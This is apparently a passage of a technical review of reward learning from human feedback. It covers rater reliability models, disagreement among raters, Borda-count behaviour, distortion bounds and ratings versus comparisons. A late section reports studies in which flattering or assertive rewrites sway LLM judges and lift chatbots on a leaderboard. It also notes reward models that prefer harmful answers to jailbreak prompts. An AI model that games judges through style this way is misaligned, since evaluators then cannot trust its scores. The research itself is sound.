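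The paper's calculations use assumed values. If 20% of judgments come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of picking one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, a 50% win rate becomes 53% and the reward gap moves from 0 to 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it may add less information than expected. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

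Fatigue that makes raters less consistent without changing what they prefer would shrink the estimated reward gaps but not reorder the responses, provided prompts arrive in random order. For example, if a rater's β falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway through each session, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.74 and a gap of 3 as 2.04. If questions that need fact-checking always come last, raters judge them when tired, and accuracy gets less weight relative to other qualities. Randomizing the prompt order prevents this, but it can't prevent a shift in what raters prefer.

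Checking for either kind of drift requires knowing who made each judgment and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often include timestamps but that rater identities are less reliably available. Testing their central prediction, that a rater's preferences change with accumulated exposure to distressing content, also requires exposure records that are not public.

### What does the wrong β cost?

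*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested how a wrong β affects the learned reward, in simulations and a user study. Overestimating people's consistency could make the learned reward much worse. Estimating β from data for each type of feedback worked better than using a default value, even when people had systematic biases the model left out.

Overestimating a rater's consistency, β, is dangerous because the learner then treats a careless click as strong evidence. Suppose the learner has to decide whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1. A single vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β. If the rater's true β is 1, the odds should rise by a factor of 2.7, but a learner that assumes β = 3 raises them by a factor of 20.

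With many comparisons from equally consistent raters, the error would only change the scale of the reward. It does more damage when there are few comparisons, or when a learner combines several kinds of feedback that differ in quality. In the same study, when people demonstrated a task very badly, the learner learned more from comparisons than from the demonstrations, even with the same β for both.

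### Estimating each rater's reliability

If one rater is less consistent than another, their votes on the same pairs will show it. CrowdBT, a 2013 model that Shejole and colleagues use as a baseline, gives each rater a probability q of reporting the right preference and reverses it otherwise:

P(A beats B) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ)

A rater with q = ½ is guessing, and one with q near 0 almost always picks the wrong answer. Shejole and colleagues instead give each rater a separate β between −1 and 1, so the win rate is σ(βΔ). A negative β means the rater tends to choose the worse answer.

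The two formulas give similar probabilities when the answers are close in quality and very different ones when they are far apart. With a gap of 1, a rater with q = 0.75 picks the better answer 61.6% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62.2% of the time. With a gap of 6, the first rater picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and the second 5% of the time. CrowdBT therefore suits raters who sometimes click without looking, while a separate β suits raters who struggle with fine distinctions but notice big ones. A third model, FactorBT, combines each rater's judgment of quality with their response to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen.

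All these methods estimate scores and reliabilities together. Raters who tend to agree with the provisional scores get more influence over the next set of scores. In the β version, a rater's influence is proportional to β. A rater with a β of 0 has no effect, and a rater with a negative β has their votes counted in reverse.

The scale ambiguity remains, so researchers have to fix it by convention. Shejole and colleagues centre the rewards and hold their average size constant. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set the most trusted rater's reliability to an absolute value of 1. Comparisons can then show that one rater is twice as consistent as another, but only if the raters' pairs overlap. They can't show how consistent either rater is in absolute terms. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine rewards and reliabilities, up to a shift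 and a common factor, when comparisons link all the items and shared pairs link all the raters. The proof doesn't cover their own training experiments, which give every rater different pairs, or the many language-model datasets in which most pairs have one label.

The common factor can also be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well whether the careful raters are all right or all exactly wrong. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting training with equal trust in every rater and all reward gaps at zero, so that the first step follows the majority. In their simulations with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse option, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who favoured the worse option, it found the wrong direction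 in all 200. When most raters were reliable, starting from large random rewards found the right direction in only 36% of runs.

### What are the gains?

The gains are modest on real comparisons. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair of items correctly in the two datasets that Shejole and colleagues used.

| Method | Faces, by age | Passages, by reading level |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
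| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Separate β for each worker (BoRaEM) | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The face data contain 250,249 comparisons from 4,091 workers. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with obvious answers, which may explain why the gains were so small. The passage data had no reported filtering and show gains of 1.4 to 2.0 points, but this dataset is much smaller, with about 19 comparisons per worker, and CrowdBT leads the newer method by less than half a point. When the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all workers, the methods that estimate reliability degraded much less than plain Bradley-Terry.

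Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* that estimating each person's reliability gives more precise scores than assuming everyone is equally reliable. The proof requires that people differ in reliability, that the formula for their choices is correct and that there is plenty of data. With little data per person, the extra estimates add noise. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues, accuracy fell as they spread the same number of comparisons over more workers, and CrowdBT's accuracy fell fastest.

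The largest gains come from experiments with simulated raters. Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots using three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse behaviour. On a task of moving an object into place, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about half that for the best competing method and nearly 0% for standard training. When the fourth rater guessed instead, the other methods also learned the task and the lead narrowed. Guessers were less useful than adversaries. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters and three guessers, replacing one guesser with an adversary raised the final reward from 263 to 533, because the method could reverse the adversary's votes.

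These tests fit the method's assumptions unusually well, because each simulated rater was equally reliable on every comparison. When an adversarial rater reversed its answers only some of the time, the method mostly ignored that rater. A single β or q per person also can't correct for raters who are all better at judging fluency than accuracy. That would require a separate β for each quality, which comparisons alone can't provide.

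Hosseini and colleagues also list methods that apply reliability estimates to language models. One of them, RE-PO, estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, then reweights training accordingly. The results from faces, passages and robots are only indirect evidence for such methods, because raters of language-model answers often have no agreed truth to judge against.

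### When does a minority view look like unreliability?

Reliability models treat a rater's agreement with the estimated scores as evidence of skill, and the majority largely determines those scores. This makes sense for tasks with a right answer, such as judging someone's age from their face. Xie and colleagues say their method is for judgments in which people differ in expertise, not in what they want. When raters hold different values, these models can count a consistent minority's answers against what that minority prefers.

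Suppose 70% of raters prefer direct answers and 30% prefer cautious ones. Both groups have a reliability of β = 1, and each values its preferred answer 1 unit more than the other. The direct answer wins 59% of comparisons, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit gives it a lead of 0.37. A model that allows negative reliabilities fits the data better by giving the direct answer a lead of 1 and the minority a β of −1. Every minority vote for caution then counts as evidence for directness, and the minority ends up worse off than if the developer had ignored its votes.

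The problem is less obvious when the minority agrees with everyone else about most things. If those raters share the majority's view of accuracy and differ only about caution, the model may give them a lower but still positive β. Their judgments of accuracy then count for less too, although they are as good as anyone's. Limiting β to zero or above stops the model from reversing these raters' votes, but it can still give them less weight.

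Repeated questions can help tell the two apart. When shown a pair with a gap of 1 for a second time, a rater with β = 3 gives the same verdict about 91% of the time, whether or not the majority agrees, compared with 50% for a guesser. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a rater who truly gives the same verdict 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98%, which is precise enough to spot most guessers but not to weight raters finely. The repeated pairs should also be about equally close for every rater, since people change their minds more often about close pairs.

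A high repeat rate shows only that a rater is applying some stable standard. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both will give the same verdicts when asked again. Before discounting either of them, a developer needs to find out whether they misunderstood the question or want different things from the answer. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but estimating reliability can't resolve a difference in what raters want.

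## What does the reward mean when raters disagree or prefer in cycles?

When raters want different things, an answer's Bradley-Terry score mostly reflects how often it beats the answers raters compared it with. The score reflects little of how strongly each group cares, so an answer that most raters slightly prefer can get a higher reward than one that a large minority badly wants. The score can also change when the developer changes which pairs raters see. One score can still predict most choices if the groups largely agree.

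### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A 1 unit more than answer B, and 40% value B 4 units more than A. On average, raters value B 1 unit more. If each rater votes once for the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the votes and a Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The reward is biased towards the larger group's choice, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias.

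*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

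The result changes if raters make more mistakes on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the 60/40 example, only 73% of the majority would pick A, while 98% of the minority would pick B. B would win 55% of the votes and get the higher reward, but lead by only 0.22 instead of 1. The table shows how much these mistakes help.

| A's lead among the 60% | B's lead among the 40% | B's average lead | B's learned lead, raters always pick their favourite | B's learned lead, raters choose noisily |
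|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | −0.41 | −0.11 |

If the majority prefers A by more than 1.61, A wins no matter how strongly the minority feels, because the minority has only 40% of the votes. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same problem, in which the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

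Average value isn't obviously the right target, though. Averaging assumes that one unit of value means the same for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Is a split vote noise or disagreement?

An even split between two answers has at least three possible explanations. Every rater may be unsure, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may see a tie and guess. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test can distinguish these explanations using only anonymous forced choices. The explanations call for different responses, such as averaging out the noise, training separate models for the two groups, or asking raters for more information.

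Asking the same rater twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. If 60% of ratings favor A over B, two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Raters in two fixed camps would never contradict themselves, while raters who all had the same 60% chance of picking A would do so 48% of the time. Subtracting the self-contradiction rate from the rate of disagreement between raters therefore measures how much of the disagreement lasts. If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, for example, stable differences between people account for 28 of the 48 percentage points of disagreement.

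Repeating comparisons doesn't reveal hidden ties, so the developer also needs to let some raters call a tie or abstain. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two kinds of data together are enough to separate all three explanations. But the method assumes that a rater's first and second answers are related only through their stable preferences, which wouldn't hold if the rater remembered the first answer.

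The method could also take a lot of data. With the thresholds from the paper's simulations, the method's guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated judgments of a single pair for 95% confidence. That bound is conservative, and 64 or fewer repeats were usually enough in the simulations. However, the researchers tested the method only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions. Stable disagreement can also come from differences in reliability rather than values.

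### What the fitted score summarises

When no set of scores matches all the win rates, training finds the closest compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what "closest" means. If A really beats B with probability p and the model predicts q = σ(Δ), the mismatch for that pair is

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

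This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also used in the KL penalty. Training minimises its average over all pairs, weighted by how often raters compared each one, so frequently compared pairs affect the scores more than rare ones.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the result has a simple interpretation. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ σ(r_A − r_other) = Σ P(A beats other)

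The left side rises with A's score, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. Ranking answers by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters rank it above the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward ranking matches the Borda count even when raters have different preferences.

The Borda winner, the answer with the highest average win rate, can lose a direct vote to another answer, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A, and all vote accordingly. A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each. But B beats C unanimously, so B's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's.

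That may be a reasonable outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But it depends on which pairs the developer collects:

| How often raters compare A with B | A's learned lead over B |
|---|---|
| As often as each other pair | −0.31 |
| Twice as often | 0.00 |
| Eight times as often | 0.29 |
| They compare only A and B | 0.41 |

No rater changed their mind between these rows. Adding near-copies of C to the pool would favour B, because it has the same effect as comparing A and B with C more often. A separate effect is that raters may judge two answers differently when a third is shown.

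The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want A claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 70% to 40%, and A gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order does match the order by average value if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because students disagree much more strongly about the grant than about other content. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that the average reward across rater types is the best target for a single policy, but that learning it requires more information about the raters.

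A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the reward reflects people's values either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as a good model and a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the good model's probability of writing it divided by the bad model's. If the good model happens to use more bullet points, the reward will favour bullet points.

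### How much value can this lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value that the method achieves

A distortion of 2 means that the policy delivers half the average value it could have. The bounds below describe the worst case over all possible groups of raters. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses noisily, with the same rater consistency, β, for everyone. The key quantity is

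D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| Method | Worst-case distortion, policy free to move | Worst-case distortion, policy must stay near its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF or DPO | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

If a rater picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, D is 2.34 and D² is 5.5. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average value, while RLHF guarantees 18%, and only if the policy is free to move. With noisier raters, at β = 1, D is only 1.08. The guarantee improves because the raters' mistakes reveal how strongly they feel, provided there are enough votes.

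No method can beat D with one comparison per rater because some groups of raters with different values produce identical votes. Suppose 19% of raters value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every pair of answers splits the votes almost evenly. The special answer has an average value of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the votes identifies it. With several comparisons per rater, the bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other.

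RLHF does worse when most comparisons include an answer that the policy can't easily produce. With β still at 4.6, suppose 95% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 5% value only B, at 1. A's average value is 0.21 and B's is 0.05, and A wins 70% of direct comparisons with B. Against C, however, A wins 5.1% and B wins 5.9%. If raters compare A and B with C 100 times as often as with each other, B's fitted reward is about 0.08 higher than A's. If the starting model almost never writes C and the policy has to stay close to that model, the policy chooses mainly between A and B. RLHF then shifts it towards B, which has about a quarter of A's average value.

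Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning avoids this problem by using the win rates instead of reducing them to one score per answer. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same distance of the starting model. In the example, it would choose A over B. It doesn't solve the problem of the weak majority, though, because with only two answers and no limit on the policy, it also picks whichever gets more than half the votes.

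These are worst-case results for a single prompt, so they don't show how much value a typical RLHF model loses. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can represent any mix of answers and leave out errors in generalising from one prompt to another. The exponential result also relies on raters comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model writes. How badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match is an open question, and that case is closer to what happens when a developer has raters compare the starting model's own answers. If the developer instead selects the two answers in each pair together, so that some combinations appear far more often than others, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any β.

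### Can a developer identify the groups?

If the developer knew which raters wanted what, they could train a model for each group or weigh the groups deliberately. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that one pairwise choice from each anonymous rater isn't enough to work this out, however many raters take part. For example, if half the raters like exactly what the other half dislike, and equally strongly, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

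Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can reveal whether they disagree or are indifferent. Suppose half the raters value the answers at 1, 0 and −1, and the other half value them at −1, 0 and 1. If raters choose by the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the middle answer gets 24% of the votes and the other two get 38% each. Indifferent raters would give each answer a third. The middle answer does worse because it is neither group's favourite, which pairwise votes can't show.

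The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires each rater's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between people. The answers have to vary enough in those features, and a rater's type must not affect which prompts and answers they see. The distribution of weights also can't have tails that are too heavy. Pairwise choices can work too if a developer knows who made each choice and each rater judges enough varied pairs to reveal their weights. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features.

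The rankings used to train InstructGPT contained this kind of information, but splitting rankings into pairs discards it unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking.

Three-way choices help but don't fully solve the problem. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. Their method sorts raters into types while training a model for each type. For the opposed types, the best model in the set predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when trained on pairs, and 58.4% for both when trained on triples. When the true types were known and data was plentiful, accuracy was 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third type, triples did slightly worse than pairs, at 63.4% compared with 65.1%.

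### Preferences that go in circles

A group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

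A single rater's judgments can also form a cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists such cycles among the known weaknesses of pairwise comparison. But counting cycles doesn't show how often a single score per answer fails to represent a rater's preferences, because ordinary noise produces cycles too. If three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a rater with β = 1 judges each pair once, the judgments form a cycle about 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a rater who chooses at random.

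Display order can also create cycles. If three equally good answers appear in pairs, with A before B, B before C, and C before A, a rater with a position effect of γ = 1 produces a cycle 41% of the time.

With repeated votes, a developer can tell a real cycle from noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to zero. In the example with three equal groups, each is 0.693, so they add up to 2.08. If the total stays far from zero as votes accumulate, and the developer has balanced the display order, no single score can fit the preferences.

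### How well can one rough score do?

A score can be wrong in these ways and still be useful, because people often agree about which answer is better. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. One shared DPO model predicted choices with 68.1% to 75.4% accuracy, depending on the country. Separate models for each country reached 70.3% to 77.9%, though the shared model did slightly better for Mexico. But for the two opposed personality types, a shared model did little better than guessing, with 53.2% and 51.2% accuracy.

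Predicting choices well also doesn't guarantee a good reward. In the opening example with raters who always pick their favourite, scoring A above B predicts 60% of votes correctly, which is the best any single score can do, even though B has the higher average value.

Reward models trained on the HH-RLHF dataset show that a small drop in accuracy can come with a much larger problem. Half the dataset's comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was more harmless, but a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used in each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

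| Training data | Correct on helpfulness | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Combining the data lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only 4.4 points, but the combined model preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the training judgments conflict. Ranking answers by the average of that range put the harmful answer first for 32.1% of jailbreak prompts. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of the range cut this to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. The method doesn't require data on which question each rater was answering, but it penalises any answer that people disagree about,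 which is itself a value judgment. In the Pell Grant example, that could push the grant information even further down the ranking.

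## Do ratings reach the same verdicts as comparisons, and which are easier to sway?

Ratings and comparisons of the same two answers often disagree, usually because one format produces a tie and the other a winner. In the main test of which format is easier to sway, a confident or flattering style swayed LLM judges far more often when they compared two answers than when they rated each one alone. That test had no human raters. An advantage of comparisons is that raters tend to agree more about which items are best.

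### The same answers, judged both ways

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first systematic test of the two formats. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. People did both tasks for 500 of the pairs. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a verdict, so that the higher-rated answer won and equal ratings counted as a tie.

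The two formats gave different verdicts on nearly 60% of pairs, for people and GPT-3.5 alike. The paper's full counts show what kind of disagreement this was:

| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Opposite winners, among pairs with a winner in both formats | 34% | 38% |
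| Same verdict, if the two formats were unrelated | 33% | 38% |

About three-quarters of the human mismatches involve a tie. Reversals are much rarer, but they still occur in a third of the pairs where ratings and comparisons both picked a winner, which is a lot given that unrelated verdicts would reverse half of them. The last row shows that two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins would match almost as often as these did.

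Some of that comes from how the study handled ties. The human comparison form labelled its tie option "Use Sparingly", while nothing on the rating form discouraged equal ratings. GPT-3.5 had no tie option. The researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the display order, so its 47% tie rate measures how often position decided the verdict.

Ordinary disagreement between people explains much of the rest. Different people worked on the two formats, 13 on each, and the answers were often close. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between comparisons and ratings, so switching format seems to matter about as much as switching rater. (The match is a little too kind to the formats. The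 table sets three people against three, which removes some noise, and two panels of three using one format would probably agree more often than 62.7%.)

A third set of judgments in the paper supports the same conclusion. Raters saw both answers together and gave each a rating from 1 to 7. Those ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, even though both sets used the same scale. Either seeing the answers together changes what raters notice, or most of these mismatches are noise on close pairs. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but its ratings suggest that the mismatches were closer calls. The answers' human ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner and 1.28 points when they produced opposite winners.

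One of the human examples shows how the format could change what raters notice. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Both answers broke the rules. The first was short and had no blank, and the second was a rambling story about an orange that gave away the answer at the end. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, and one of those two called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The three people who rated the first answer gave it 4, 4 and 5. Three others gave the second 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it had broken.

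The paper is inconsistent about whether comparing rewards charm and rating rewards obedience. This example suggests that they do, but the abstract says the opposite, that people rated dense answers higher and put accuracy first when comparing. Length shows no pattern either. The answers people preferred and the ones they rejected in comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers were no longer than lower-rated ones. However, a cap on answer length left little room for a length preference to appear.

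### Which policy is better depends on how people judge it

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, leaving out the ties. They used best-of-64 selection instead of reinforcement learning, so Alpaca wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

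| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The paper concludes that each way of judging favours the policy trained on the same format. The results from human judges support this convincingly only for comparisons, where people clearly favoured the comparison-trained policy. Under ratings, the two policies' win rates differed by only 0.7 points, which is too small to show a preference because, with 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points.

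With GPT-3.5 as the judge, each policy won under the feedback format it was trained on. In a repeat with a smaller reward model, the rating-trained policy won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so this may show only that it consistently favors somewhat different responses in each format. The loss function doesn't seem to be the cause, because the pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues' matched test on HelpSteer2 also found little difference between regression and Bradley-Terry models once both used all the label information.

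A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement. Some of the 11.2 points could come from a preference people show only when they see two answers side by side, whereas most users see one answer at a time.

### Adding confidence, wordiness or flattery

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant style affects ratings or comparisons more. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions, and recorded which answer each LLM judge preferred. A second model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, under instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. For ratings, they compared the two answers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the rewrite.

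The rewrites flipped about 35% of comparison verdicts and 9% of rating verdicts. The type of rewrite hardly mattered. Assertiveness flipped 35.5% of comparisons and 9.0% of ratings, wordiness 35.2% and 9.3%, and flattery 34.9% and 9.7%.

A second experiment used answers that a program could check. Each of its 400 prompts set three formatting rules, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three, then restyled versions that did too. The judges were told to assess only the formatting and ignore length, so the right verdict was always a tie.

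| Judge | Comparisons flipped by a rewrite | Ratings flipped by a rewrite | Ties when comparing matched answers | Equal ratings for matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges could call a tie in the comparisons but almost never did. If they saw the answers as equal, the Rao-Kupper tie parameter θ would be between 1.05 and 1.16, far below the 2.5 to 3.7 fitted earlier to three people. Adding a tie option is therefore not enough to stop an LLM judge from picking a winner on style. The two large judges were no harder to sway than the small ones.

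Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could exploit this to climb a leaderboard. They used Elo to rank six chatbots on MT-Bench twice, once from the judges' comparisons and once from verdicts derived from the 1-to-7 scores. They then made the answers of the bottom three chatbots in each ranking more assertive and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose sharply in the comparison-based ranking, although the content of their answers had not improved. The changes in the score-based ranking were smaller.

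The leaderboard result is weaker evidence than the flip rates. The bottom three chatbots under ratings were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so the two tests used edited answers from different chatbots. The ratings also placed Alpaca-13B, a small early model, above GPT-4. The ranking under ratings barely moved, but that stability is not much use if the ranking was wrong to begin with.

### Are ratings robust or only coarse?

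A seven-point scale misses most small changes, which might be the whole reason ratings looked so steady. Suppose an assertive style raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.1 points, and the judge then rounds to a whole number. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the rating changes for only 10% of answers, and the other 90% of matched pairs tie. A judge with the same impressions who compares the two answers directly would pick the assertive one every time.

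On this account, a lean of roughly 0.07 to 0.15 points would produce the equal ratings in the table, if every change went the same way. (The paper describes the ratings both as whole numbers and as probability-weighted averages. Unrounded averages would very rarely tie exactly, so the scores presumably ended up as whole numbers.) The count of flips favours ratings for the same reason. An answer that trails by one point only ties if it gains a point, and it has to gain two to count as a flip.

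Rounding hides a judge's slight preference for a style in any single rating, but one answer in ten gains a full point, so the average still rises by 0.1. A reward model trained on many ratings would learn that preference at the correct size relative to real differences. If breaking a formatting rule lowers the rating by a full point, the reward model learns that the rule matters ten times as much as the style. If a consistent judge compares answers instead, an answer with the preferred style always beats an otherwise equal one, and so does an answer that follows the rule, so the labels don't record how much more the rule matters. Ratings can therefore lead to a less biased reward even when the judge's underlying preference is the same in both formats.

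Coarseness can't explain everything, though. Tripathi and colleagues also had GPT-4 write worse answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and made those answers assertive. The judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, evaluated them against plain answers that followed the rules. Without the assertive style, the judges usually identified the better answer with both comparisons and ratings. With it, their accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but barely changed with ratings.

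The ratings reflected the broken rules, so insensitivity alone doesn't seem to explain why the ratings were steady. Seeing the two answers together seems to make the judge give style more weight, because a lean towards style a tenth the size of a broken rule should not have reversed the comparisons. Still, a broken rule of this kind is a fairly large fault that a program can detect, so the test doesn't show that ratings pick up small differences in accuracy or clarity.

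The rule-breaking test also used only one kind of style and two judges. The MT-Bench test had no neutral rewrite to show how many verdicts would flip after any change of wording, and making an answer sound more expert might also improve it. The researchers did not use GPT models as judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the answers. All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

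Older results from *The Comparative Trap* (2024) point in the same direction, but less strongly. On 319 pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look appealing, GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 46.1% of cases with ratings and 42.3% with comparisons, a difference small enough to be chance. How the comparison was run made a much larger difference. Asking the judge to reason before comparing lowered its accuracy to 29.5%, while PrePair, a comparison procedure proposed in the paper, raised it to 59.9%. Comparing answers may therefore be less of a problem than how the judge compares them.

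### Why comparisons can be more reliable

The best-matched evidence from people comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three categories. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The same specialists then compared pairs of those paintings on the same five qualities, with a tie option. Any difference between the formats therefore can't come from using different groups of raters, as it could in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

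| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' full rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Correct ordering of a good, a medium and a poor painting | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of pairs on which an expert's ranking matches the group's | 0.787 | 0.694 |

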